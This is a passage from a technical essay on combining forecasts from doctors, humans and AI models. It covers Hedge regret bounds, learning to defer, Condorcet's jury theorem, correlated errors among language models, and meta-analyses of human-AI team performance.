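Regret here means the number of mistakes the algorithm makes beyond those of the best agent. To bound it, follow the total weight W, which starts at N for N agents. If the algorithm has probability p of following a wrong agent in some case, W is then multiplied by 1 − p(1 − e^(−η)), which by a lemma of Hoeffding's is at most e^(−ηp + η²/8). Let L be the algorithm's expected number of mistakes over T cases. Multiplying the T factors together shows that W ends no higher than N·e^(−ηL + η²T/8). It also ends no lower than the weight of the best agent, which is e^(−ηL*) if that agent made L* mistakes. Comparing the two limits and taking logarithms gives

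L ≤ L* + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) minimizes the sum of the last two terms, which is then √(T ln N / 2). With two experts and 10,000 cases, the algorithm therefore makes, on average, at most about 59 more mistakes than the better expert, or 0.6 percentage points. With ten experts the limit rises to about 107. With two experts and only 100 cases it is about 6, or 6 percentage points.

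The proof does not assume that the agents are calibrated or independent, or that later cases resemble earlier ones. It does depend on the random choice. If two agents always disagree, then for any method that picks between them without using chance, some sequence of outcomes makes every pick wrong. Over 10,000 cases, the method would make 10,000 mistakes, while the better agent would make at most 5,000.

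Hedge doesn't quite meet the worst-member standard. Suppose two agents take turns being wrong, starting with the first, so that each makes 5,000 mistakes in 10,000 cases. After each of the first agent's mistakes, Hedge gives slightly more weight to the second, who is wrong next. Its expected number of mistakes is about 5,029, more than either agent makes. Its expected error rate is therefore 0.3 percentage points higher than theirs, and the bound ensures that any such gap becomes negligible as the number of cases grows.

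### A separate choice for each combination of forecasts

Hedge's guarantee compares it only with single agents. To compete with every possible combining rule, Guo and colleagues run a separate copy of the algorithm for each combination of forecasts. Each copy chooses between yes and no instead of choosing between agents, and it learns only from cases in which the agents gave that combination of forecasts.

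Adding up the earlier bound over m combinations of forecasts gives at most √(mT ln 2 / 2) extra mistakes in total, now compared with the best combining rule chosen after seeing all the outcomes. For two doctors with four possible pairs of forecasts and 10,000 patients, that is about 118 extra mistakes. The bound is half the one in Guo and colleagues' theorem.

| Right answers in 10,000 patients | City | County |
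|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Best rule in hindsight | 8,000 | 7,500 |
| Hedge between the two doctors, at least | 7,441 | 7,441 |
| Separate Hedge for each pair, at least | 7,882 | 7,382 |

The last two rows are expected numbers. No fixed rule could suit both hospitals, but this method learns from the diagnoses which hospital it is in. In the city it is more accurate than either doctor. In the county there is nothing to gain from combining the forecasts, and learning this adds at most 118 mistakes. With ten agents and ten billion combinations, the method would be useless because hardly any combination would occur twice. The hospital would have to sort its cases into broader groups.

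### Learning when to defer

In learning to defer, a program learns which cases a model should pass to a human. It learns from past cases for which it has the model's answer, the human's answer and the outcome. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) describe two examples in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*. Madras and colleagues base the decision on the model's confidence, and Mozannar and Sontag also adapt the model to the human it works with.

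The simplest version needs only the cases where the doctors disagree. In the city, the radiologist gives some patients a 70% chance of being ill while the family doctor gives them 35%. Of every 50 such patients, 30 are healthy, so the family doctor is right in 60% of these cases, even though the radiologist is better overall. If the hospital deferred to the family doctor on these patients alone, it would diagnose 160 of every 200 patients correctly, compared with 150 for the radiologist.

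The hospital would need about 150 such diagnoses to be confident of this, based on Hoeffding's inequality. If he were right in at most half of such disagreements, the chance of seeing him right in at least 60% of n of them would be at most e^(−2n × 0.1²), which falls to 5% at n = ln 20 / 0.02, or about 150. An exact binomial calculation lowers the number to about 80, because Hoeffding's inequality gives only an upper bound on the chance. In the city, one patient in four belongs to this group, so collecting 150 would take about 600 patients.

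A hospital that looks at many kinds of disagreement will find some in which the weaker doctor looks better by chance. The same inequality implies that it would need about 265 labelled cases of each kind to be 95% confident about ten kinds at once. It also needs diagnoses for patients on both sides of each disagreement, which the German screening study doesn't report for the alerts that radiologists rejected.

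Assumptions can replace some of the past outcomes. Kerrigan and colleagues combined a person's choice of label for a picture with a model's probabilities, assuming that the two were independent given the true label. With ten labelled pictures, they could fit a combination that was more accurate than either the person or the model. They also devised a version that needs no true labels, but it needs more of the person's answers. Mozannar and Sontag had needed relatively many human labels to show an improvement on the same set of pictures.

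### Patients an algorithm can't tell apart

A doctor who is less accurate than an algorithm may still have useful information that the algorithm lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) examines whether experts add anything that no algorithmic rule could capture, which can't be determined by comparing overall accuracy. If two patients have identical X-rays, an algorithm that uses only the X-ray must give both the same forecast, but a doctor who has examined them may know which one is ill.

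Identical X-rays are rare, so Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for groups of patients who are alike for the purposes of prediction. They start from a class of models F, such as all the models that a hospital could feasibly train. A group S is α-indistinguishable if, for every model f in F,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

where X is the data the models see and Y is the outcome. In other words, within the group, no model's forecasts rise and fall with the outcome to any important degree. For many classes of models, an efficient procedure can divide all the cases into groups of this kind.

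The method then looks at past outcomes in each group separately and fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from the doctor's forecast. Let Ŷ be that forecast. Alur and colleagues prove that, in every group and for every model f in F,

squared error of the line + 4·Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ squared error of f + 2α,

where the covariance is taken within the group. If the doctor's forecast has no connection with the outcome in some group, the line is flat and the method ignores the doctor there.

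Suppose an algorithm at the city hospital sees only the scans, so it gives all 100 patients with suspicious scans a 70% chance of being ill. The family doctor gives 55% to 50 of them, all of whom are ill, and 35% to the other 50, of whom 20 are ill. The fitted line turns his 55% into 100% and his 35% into 40%. This lowers the squared error from 0.21 to 0.12, a reduction of 0.09. The theorem guarantees a reduction of only 0.0036 because it has to hold even for a doctor whose forecasts vary as widely as possible.

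Among the patients with clear scans, the line slopes the other way. Only 5 of the 50 to whom the family doctor gives 55% are ill, compared with 15 of the 50 to whom he gives 35%, so the method turns 55% into 10% and 35% into 30%. The outcomes here support lowering the forecast when the doctor is more worried, which no sensible person would choose to do in advance. The method's four forecasts are the same as those the family doctor gave after reading the radiologist's report, and past outcomes let the hospital work them out without him. In the county, the line for suspicious scans is flat, because 35 of the 50 patients given each forecast are ill.

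When Alur and colleagues applied the method to X-rays of patients who might have a collapsed lung, the algorithms were more accurate than the doctors on average. For nearly 30% of the patients, though, the doctors' judgment could improve the algorithms' predictions, and the method could identify this group in advance. This result doesn't show why the doctors help. They may have information that isn't in the X-ray, or they may see a pattern in it that no model in F can represent. The guarantee also concerns squared error, so it doesn't ensure that more patients are classified correctly.

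### When the cases change

Each of these methods fails differently when new patients aren't like the old ones. Guo and colleagues show how a change can defeat a decision maker who sees only forecasts. Over the first 100 of 300 days, two calibrated experts both give a 50% chance of rain. On each of the remaining 200 days, one expert says 50% and the other is certain. Each expert is the certain one on 100 of those days.

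If the certain forecasts are all 0%, the last 200 days are dry. Each expert has then said 50% on 200 days, of which 100 must be rainy, so it must have rained on all of the first 100 days. If the certain forecasts are all 100%, the first 100 days were all dry, by the same reasoning. Nobody can know during those first 100 days which case will occur, so whatever a decision maker does, they must expect to be wrong on at least 50 of those days in one of the two cases. Guo and colleagues can guarantee that a decision maker will learn the rule with the best guarantee from forecasts alone only if each day's combination of forecasts is drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

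Hedge's bound holds however the forecasters' accuracy changes, but it may then guarantee little. Suppose one doctor is always right and the other always wrong for 5,000 patients, and they swap for the next 5,000. Hedge soon gives the first doctor nearly all the weight, and after the swap it takes almost another 5,000 patients to shift that weight to the second. It makes about 5,000 mistakes, which is within its bound because each doctor also makes 5,000, but someone who switched doctors at the right moment would have made none. A hospital can reduce this risk by giving less weight to older outcomes, but Hedge then learns from fewer cases.

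A change can also fail to show up in the forecasts. Suppose a hospital has learned from the city's patients to follow the family doctor when he gives 35% and the radiologist gives 70%, and its patients gradually become like the county's. Both doctors are still calibrated, and every pair of forecasts is as common as before. But the hospital is now right for 130 patients in 200, when it could be right for 150 by following the radiologist. The family doctor will be right, on average, for 6 of the next 20 patients on whom the hospital follows him, down from 12. The hospital will notice only if it is still checking the diagnoses.

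## Independent judgments and correlated errors

Even a hospital with no records can have a guarantee if its doctors judge independently. The oldest result of this kind is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters each answer yes or no, each is right with the same probability above one half, and whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. As *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states the theorem, the majority's accuracy then rises as the group grows and approaches 100%.

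To see why, add two voters to a group of 2m + 1. They can change the majority only if it was ahead by one vote and both of them side with the minority. Write q for 1 − p and N for the number of ways to choose m voters out of 2m + 1. The newcomers correct a wrong majority with probability N·p^(m+2)·q^(m+1) and overturn a right one with probability N·p^(m+1)·q^(m+2), so the majority's accuracy rises by

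N(pq)^(m+1)(p − q),

which is positive. With 60% voters, going from one voter to three adds 0.24 × 0.2, or 4.8 percentage points. Five voters reach 68%, eleven reach 75% and 101 reach 98%. Without independence, the majority could instead become less accurate as the group grew.

If an odd number of doctors judge independently and each is right more than half the time, their majority is at least as accurate as the worst of them, even if their accuracies differ. If every doctor were only as accurate as the worst, the majority would be at least as accurate as any one of them, by Condorcet's theorem. Raising the doctors one at a time to their true accuracies can't make the majority less accurate, because a doctor's vote matters only when the others are evenly split, and the majority is then right exactly when that doctor is.

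Independence is a stronger assumption than it may seem. If 10% of patients are ill and every doctor says every patient is healthy, each doctor is right 90% of the time, but they all make the same mistakes.

### Giving better voters more weight

A majority vote among independent judges can still be less accurate than the best judge. Suppose three doctors judge independently, with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%. The majority is right if the first doctor and at least one of the others are right, or if the first is wrong and both others are right. This has probability 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.868, so a hospital should follow the first doctor. If the first doctor's accuracy is only 80%, the majority's accuracy is 0.826, and the hospital should follow the vote.

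Nitzan and Paroush found the best rule for independent voters in 1982. According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), it gives a voter with accuracy pᵢ the weight

wᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

and chooses the answer with the greater total weight. The reason is simple if yes and no are equally likely beforehand and each voter is equally accurate on both. A yes vote from voter i is pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) times as likely when the answer is yes as when it is no, and a no vote is that many times as likely when the answer is no. Independence lets us multiply these ratios, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

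One voter should decide alone when that voter's weight is at least the total weight of the others, that is, when the voter's odds of being right are at least the product of the others' odds. A doctor who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, while two 70% doctors together have (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, so the 90% doctor should overrule them. An 80% doctor has odds of only 4 to 1, so the two 70% doctors can outvote that doctor if they agree. With two voters, the better one always prevails. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that the optimal rule is then exactly as accurate as the better voter, so two independent yes-or-no votes can't produce complementarity under these assumptions.

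When independent voters are equally accurate, the chance that a given majority is right depends only on its margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when it wins by eight votes to six. Two advisers who agree are just as likely to be right, because six of the eight majority votes are cancelled by the six opposing votes.

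A hospital can estimate these weights from calibrated doctors' average confidence, without knowing any diagnoses. But it would do better to use each forecast directly. A doctor who is 75% accurate overall may be 99% sure about one patient and 51% sure about another, yet both answers count equally under a fixed weight.

### Multiplying the odds

Let o be the odds of yes implied by the base rate, and let oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) be the odds implied by agent i's forecast. If agent i is calibrated, Bayes' rule gives

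oᵢ/o = Pr(agent i reports pᵢ | yes) / Pr(agent i reports pᵢ | no).

So oᵢ/o measures how strongly the forecast favours yes. If the forecasts are independent among the cases with each outcome, these ratios multiply:

combined odds = o × (o₁/o) × … × (oₙ/o).

With two agents and a base rate of 50%, o is 1 and the combined odds are o₁o₂. They favour yes when p₁p₂ is greater than (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which simplifies to p₁ + p₂ > 1. Averaging the forecasts gives the same answer, and so does following the most confident agent, because the sum exceeds 1 exactly when the forecast further from one half is above one half. Both rules are therefore optimal here, and neither can be less accurate than the better agent. This no longer holds with three agents. Forecasts of 99%, 20% and 20% average 46%, which favours no, but their odds multiply to about 6 to 1 in favour of yes.

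The base rate matters a great deal. Suppose 10% of a hospital's 1,000 patients are ill, and two doctors each use a separate test. Each test is positive for 90% of the ill and 23.3% of the healthy, so a calibrated doctor reports 30% after a positive result and 1.4% after a negative one. If the tests are independent among the ill and among the healthy, the patients divide as follows:

| Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Patients | Ill |
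|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 130 | 81 |
| 30% | 1.4% | 170 | 9 |
| 1.4% | 30% | 170 | 9 |
| 1.4% | 1.4% | 530 | 1 |

Suppose 10% of 1,000 patients are ill, and two doctors use tests that are independent given whether the patient is ill. If both tests are positive and each doctor forecasts a 30% chance of illness, the combined probability is 62%. Each doctor's odds are 3/7 and the base rate's are 1/9, so the combined odds are (3/7)²/(1/9) = 81/49. Neither doctor alone would treat anyone, which is the right decision for 900 patients. Treating only the 130 patients with two positive tests is the right decision for 932.

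This rule isn't reliable in the sense used so far, because a reliable rule must agree with the doctors when they are unanimous. It works because the hospital knows the base rate and that the tests are independent. The hospital wouldn't need to assume independence if it had counted the pairs of forecasts. Each doctor's 1.4% group contains only 10 ill patients, so at least 80 of the 130 must be ill.

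Independence alone doesn't make averaging reliable. In the next hospital, 400 of 2,000 patients are ill, and two calibrated doctors again have independent evidence:

| Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Average | Patients | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 65 | 64 |
| 80% | 13.3% | 46.7% | 135 | 96 |
| 13.3% | 80% | 46.7% | 135 | 96 |
| 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 1,665 | 144 |

Each doctor is wrong about 280 patients. Averaging their forecasts is wrong about 337. Following the most confident doctor is also wrong about 337, because it favors a forecast of 13.3% over one of 80%, which is closer to one half. A forecast of 13.3% is only weak evidence of health, since it is just a little below the 20% base rate. Multiplying the odds and correcting for the base rate reduces the number of mistakes to 223.

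### When the evidence is correlated

Two doctors who read the same scan or learned from the same textbook don't have independent evidence. The simplest way to show the effect of correlation is to treat each agent's evidence as a normally distributed number. Suppose the answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Agent i's number has mean dᵢ/2 when the answer is yes and −dᵢ/2 when it is no, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The strength dᵢ measures how well the evidence separates the two outcomes. The agent answers yes when the number is positive and is right with probability Φ(dᵢ/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

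Let r be the correlation between the two agents' numbers among cases with the same outcome. The best combination of the two is as good as a single agent with strength D, where

D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁d₂)/(1 − r²).

Subtracting d₁² shows what the second agent adds to the first:

D² − d₁² = (d₂ − r·d₁)²/(1 − r²).

A square can't be negative, so the second agent never hurts if the hospital knows r and combines the evidence correctly. If agent 1 is the better of the two, following that agent alone is optimal exactly when d₂ = r·d₁. The table gives the accuracy of the best combination for two pairs of agents:

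| Correlation r | Both agents 84.1% accurate | One 84.1%, the other 69.1% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 97.7% | 93.7% |
| 0 | 92.1% | 86.8% |
| 0.5 | 87.6% | 84.1% |
| 0.8 | 85.4% | 86.8% |
| 0.9 | 84.8% | 91.3% |

In the last column the strengths are 2 and 1, so the second agent adds nothing to the first at r = 0.5. This happens when a specialist averages four equally good measurements and a trainee sees only one of them, because the specialist already has all the trainee's information.

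When the correlation r is above 0.5, the trainee's opinion becomes useful again. It now consists mostly of the same random error that affects the specialist's, so the best rule subtracts part of it to cancel that error. This works only if the hospital knows r well. If r were really 0.3, subtracting part of the trainee's opinion would give a less accurate estimate than the specialist's judgment alone.

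When two agents are equally accurate, adding the second improves the forecast whenever r is below 1. With d₁ = d₂ = d, the formula becomes D² = 2d²/(1 + r), which is then greater than d². For n equally accurate agents with the same correlation r between every pair, D² = nd²/(1 + (n − 1)r). If r is positive, D² can't rise above d²/r, however many agents there are. For example, if each agent is 80% accurate and r = 0.6, the combined accuracy is limited to 86%.

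In this model, averaging two agents' forecasts never falls below the worse agent, whatever the correlation. A calibrated agent's log-odds are dᵢ times the number the agent sees, so averaging answers yes when the two log-odds add up to more than zero. The strength of that rule is

(d₁² + d₂²)/√(d₁² + d₂² + 2r·d₁d₂).

When agent 2 is the weaker, d₁² + d₂² is at least d₂(d₁ + d₂). The denominator is at most d₁ + d₂, so the strength is at least d₂. With the 84.1% and 69.1% agents and r = 0.5, averaging is right 82.8% of the time, which is worse than the better agent but much better than the weaker one. High correlation alone therefore doesn't make a group less accurate than its worst member. The 32-patient hospital had a pattern of errors that normal distributions don't produce.

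### A claimed limit on useful correlation

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) claims that complementarity becomes impossible when the correlation between two agents' errors, with each answer coded as right or wrong, exceeds a certain threshold. For two agents with the same accuracy a, the paper puts this threshold at about a and claims that above it no rule using the agents' answers and confidence can beat the better agent. A footnote limits the exact formula to agents whose accuracy is near 50%, but the paper also applies it to two radiologists with 75% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.8, who supposedly couldn't gain from any such rule.

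In their model, which uses the same normal distributions, equally accurate agents gain from combining whenever r is below 1. For the two radiologists, an error correlation of 0.8 corresponds to r of about 0.96, and the best combination raises their accuracy from 75% to about 75.2%. The claim also fails for accuracies near 50%, where the threshold would be an error correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, r is about 0.71, and combining two agents that are each 51% accurate gives about 51.08%.

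The last step of the proof is mistaken. Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that as correlation rises, the chance of choosing the right agent in a disagreement falls towards one half. For equal agents, combining stops helping only when that chance is exactly one half, which in their model happens only in the limit of perfect correlation, not when the correlation reaches a.

Their data are consistent with a gain that shrinks gradually as errors become more correlated. Among 4,000 pairs of people and image classifiers, the 2,153 pairs below the correlation threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average. The other 1,847 gained 0.3 points, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.8. This suggests that highly correlated pairs gain little, but it can't show that a gain is impossible.

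Outside the model, combining forecasts can help even when the error correlation is 1. The two doctors with separate tests say no to all 1,000 patients, so they make the same 100 mistakes, but combining their forecasts reduces the number of mistakes to 68.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the odds can do serious harm when the doctors aren't independent. Suppose the two doctors in the 1,000-patient hospital use the same test. Both now report 30% for the same 300 patients, of whom 90 are ill. A hospital that believes the tests are independent calculates a 62% chance of illness and treats all 300. It makes 220 mistakes, compared with 100 for either doctor alone.

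Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when this neglect makes an AI's advice harmful. In the model, the person and the AI estimate a number, each from a set of clues drawn from a common pool. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how good both sources are but treats them as independent, and so counts the shared clues twice.

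They measure the quality of evidence by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's evidence and τ_A that of the AI's. With T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A, the advised person's mean squared error is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

The first term is the error the person would make if the evidence really were independent, and the second is the error added by the overlap. The advice always helps if λ is below one half, but if λ is above one half, it helps only when τ_A is greater than (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H). A weak AI that mostly repeats what the person knows therefore makes the person's estimates worse.

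With τ₀ = τ_H = 1 and two thirds of the AI's clues already known to the person, the mean squared errors are:

| AI's precision | Person alone | Person who neglects the overlap | AI alone | Best use of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.667 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.500 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.456 | 0.417 | 0.415 |

Adding the weakest AI does harm, adding the middle one produces complementarity, and the strongest does better without the person. With these values for τ₀ and τ_H, complementarity would be impossible at any level of AI ability if the person already knew more than three quarters of the AI's clues.

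Amin and colleagues' conclusion that automation eventually performs best as AI improves holds only for people who keep neglecting the overlap. The last column shows that someone who allowed for the overlap would always do best with both sources, although the advantage is tiny with the strongest AI. The AI adds nothing only when λ = 1, which is equivalent to d₂ = r·d₁.

The same paper gives an example of how valuable two independent opinions can be. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent flags mean 83.1%. If the AI were only repeating the doctor's reasoning, two flags would still mean 6.5%. Whether to treat the patient therefore depends almost entirely on whether the two opinions are independent, which can't be determined from the flags themselves.

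### When nobody knows how good the second agent is

A hospital can easily learn how often a new AI model's forecasts differ from a doctor's, but it needs outcomes to learn how closely they follow the truth. Byun and Wilder study a person who knows everything about their own forecasts and the AI's except how closely the AI's follow the truth. They ask when some fixed way of using the AI is sure to reduce the person's squared error.

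If the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's, an improvement is guaranteed as long as the AI's forecasts are known to have at least some minimum positive covariance δ with the truth. If the errors may be positively correlated, an improvement is guaranteed if and only if their largest possible covariance, γ, is less than δ times the share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is error. An expert's forecasts contain little error, so even slightly correlated errors can remove the guarantee.

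The earlier formula helps explain this. The second agent's evidence should be added when d₂ is greater than r·d₁ and subtracted when d₂ is smaller. Someone who knows both numbers can gain in either case, but someone who doesn't know which is larger risks adding evidence that should be subtracted. If the doctor is 84.1% accurate and r = 0.5, the hospital would need to know that the AI was more than 69.1% accurate before adding its evidence. If r is negative, the hospital would only need to know that the AI was better than chance.

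Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. For the results of 43 social science survey experiments, the human and model errors had a correlation of 0.22. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian changed this to −0.34, and the best guaranteed combination then had a squared error about 6% lower than the person's recalibrated forecasts alone. Of the 12 pairs of prompt and task, only this one turned a positive correlation negative.

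On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, the correlation was 0.96. That figure is hard to interpret because the people's mean squared error was 0.51, about twice the 0.25 that always answering 50% would give on yes-or-no questions.

### How much error language models share

Measures of shared error can be misleading. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and he concludes that the three amount to a single oracle with some noise. But he defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, so the models' errors on each question all include the same outcome. By this measure, the two doctors with independent tests would have an error correlation of 0.81. The models may well share their mistakes, but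 a correlation of 0.77 isn't enough to show that they do.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by looking only at questions that both models get wrong. Peng and Garg, who worked on this study, also worked on the theorem on combining rules. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

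This measure doesn't carry over to yes-or-no questions, where two wrong agents always give the same answer. There, what matters is how often they are wrong together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation c between two models' errors was 0.39. The average of k such votes varies as much as an average of

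k/(1 + (k − 1)c)

independent votes, which is 2.2 for the nine models. The panel was right 72% of the time, when independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time.

Correlated errors removed most of this panel's potential gain, but they didn't make it unreliable. Its members' accuracies ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%, with an average of 67.5%, and the majority narrowly beat every one of them. On two other sets of questions, the panel was less accurate than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a panel of 15 models also scored below its best member, with 84.3% compared with 90.5%.

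The effective number of votes is not a reliable guide to whether a majority vote is safe. It is 2.25 for the three agents with 60% accuracy whose majority was right only 40% of the time, but only 1 for three identical agents, whose majority is exactly as accurate as each of them.

Being newer and more accurate doesn't make models' errors more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses to a prompt. On 400 pairs from the RewardBench test, each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five smaller open-weight models. Having different makers hardly mattered, since the errors of frontier models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among three Gemini models.

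The three models' majority vote was right on 93.3% of the RewardBench pairs, slightly above the models' average of 92%. On 300 pairs from a second dataset, about the safety of responses, it was right on 68%, below their average of 71%. A majority vote can therefore be less accurate than its average member in practice. The difference here was about nine pairs, small enough that it might not recur with new pairs.

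Adding models that make different mistakes isn't always worth it. The smaller models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the frontier models'. Combining five of them with six frontier models raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy on RewardBench from 90% to 91.5%, but the three best models alone reached 93.3%. The smaller models were right only 66% of the time, and a simple majority weights all votes equally. By Nitzan and Paroush's formula for independent voters, a 92% model should count nearly four times as much as a 66% one.

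Asking one model several times helps even less. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 yes-or-no votes from 28 models on four tasks, including fact-checking and code review. They estimated the correlation between the underlying normal variables, not between the right or wrong answers. The correlation was about 0.6 for open-weight models from different families, and the median was 1.00 for repeated answers from the same model.

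They also tested what a hospital or company could gain from knowing these correlations. Using half of the cases, they chose how many yes votes a committee should require before accepting a claim or a piece of code, given the relative seriousness of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting one. They then measured the losses on the other half. A simple majority rule gave an average loss of 60.3. Choosing the threshold as if errors were independent reduced this to 52.5, and accounting for the correlations reduced it to 50.8. Most of the improvement came from considering how serious each kind of mistake was, which a committee can do without knowing how its members' errors are correlated.

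## How combined judgments have done in experiments

In experiments, people working with an AI system have on average done better than the worse of the two alone, but not as well as the better one. The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, so the results can be compared with both the worst-member and the best-member standards.

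Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, for example, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

| Combination compared with | All 370 comparisons | AI better alone (249) | People better alone (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
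| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | +0.46 |
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.74 | +0.40 |
| The AI alone | +0.30 | −0.53 | +2.20 |
| The worse of the two | +1.14 | +0.76 | +2.05 |

The average member lies halfway between the better and the worse, so the combinations must have beaten it by about 0.45. This is approximate because each row uses a slightly different standard deviation. The figures show only that the combinations did worse than the better of the human and the AI, although Vaccaro and colleagues write at one point that they did worse than "either the human alone or the AI alone", which literally means worse than both.

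Combining judgments can fail in some comparisons even when the average effect is good. The true effects behind the last row vary between comparisons, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. If they were normally distributed, about a fifth of them would be below zero. The real share may be smaller, because a few very large gains would increase the standard deviation without adding any failures.

Five results that Vaccaro and colleagues describe in detail show how much the outcome varies:

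| Task | Worse partner alone | Better partner alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% (people) | 73% (AI) | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% (AI) | 81% (people) | 90% |
| Assessing physiotherapy patients | 75% (therapists) | 87% (AI) | 93% |
| Classifying images, with the AI choosing who answers | 67% (people) | 75% (AI) | 84% |
| Summarizing posts (score out of 7) | 4.7 (AI) | 5.8 (people) | 5.5 |

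All five combinations beat the average of their members, and three beat the better member. Cabrera, Perer and Hong ran both the hotel and bird experiments, using the same interface and an equally accurate AI. The main difference was how good people were at each task to begin with.

### People who take only part of the advice

In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The pattern in the first table is what one would expect if people took some but not all of the AI's advice. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the gain of 0.46 was measured against people alone, so it means that advice from a weaker AI helped them. When the AI alone did better, its advice helped people even more, but they still did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people who are good at a task are also good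 at judging when to trust the AI.

On either explanation, always following the AI would have beaten the combination by about half a standard deviation on average in the 249 comparisons where the AI was better alone. But an organisation would have to know in advance that the AI was better, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues identified the better partner from the experiment's own results. This makes the benchmark slightly too demanding. If two partners are equally good and each measured score is typically off by two points, the higher score will overstate their true level by about one point on average. The lower score will understate it by as much, which makes the combination look better than it should when compared with the worst member.

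The kind of task mattered too. The combinations were 0.27 below the better partner when people had to choose between options or give a number, and 0.19 above when people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The second figure comes from only 34 comparisons, so the true figure could be zero. Combining forecasts is closer to the first kind of task.

None of these experiments tests the theorem of Peng and colleagues, because a person who sees both the case and the AI's answer isn't applying a fixed rule to two forecasts. When such a person does worse than the AI, the cause may be that they ignored good advice, that they followed bad advice, or that confidence didn't match accuracy. The pooled scores can't distinguish these causes. It made no significant difference whether people were told how confident the AI was.

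Experiments with generative AI show the same overall pattern. In an update to the earlier analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with generative AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 worse than the better of the two, or 0.20 worse with outlying experiments removed.

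The update gives no figure for the worst-member standard, but its comparison with people alone provides partial evidence. A combination that beats the person also beats the worse partner, because the worse partner is at best as accurate as the person. The estimated gain of 0.53 may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. Human checks covered only about 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work.

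### Following the more confident person

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested a combining rule without letting people advise each other. He had 38 people decide on their own which of two brief displays contained an odd item and rate their confidence. He then paired them on paper and, for each question, took the answer of the more confident member. Before comparing their confidence ratings, he rescaled everyone's to the same average and spread so that habitually confident people wouldn't always win.

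The better member of each pair was right 67.8% of the time, the worse member 67.0% and the more confident member 69.9%. Choosing the more confident member's answer beat the better member in 18 of the 19 pairs, so the pairs achieved complementarity without conversation. Choosing the answer of the most confident of three people raised accuracy to 71.9%. The pattern was the same for questions about which of two European countries was larger or had more people.

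Koriat then turned to tests that deliberately included questions most people get wrong. Participants judged which of two irregular lines was longer, or which of two shapes had the larger area. Combining the 39 pairs from both tasks gives:

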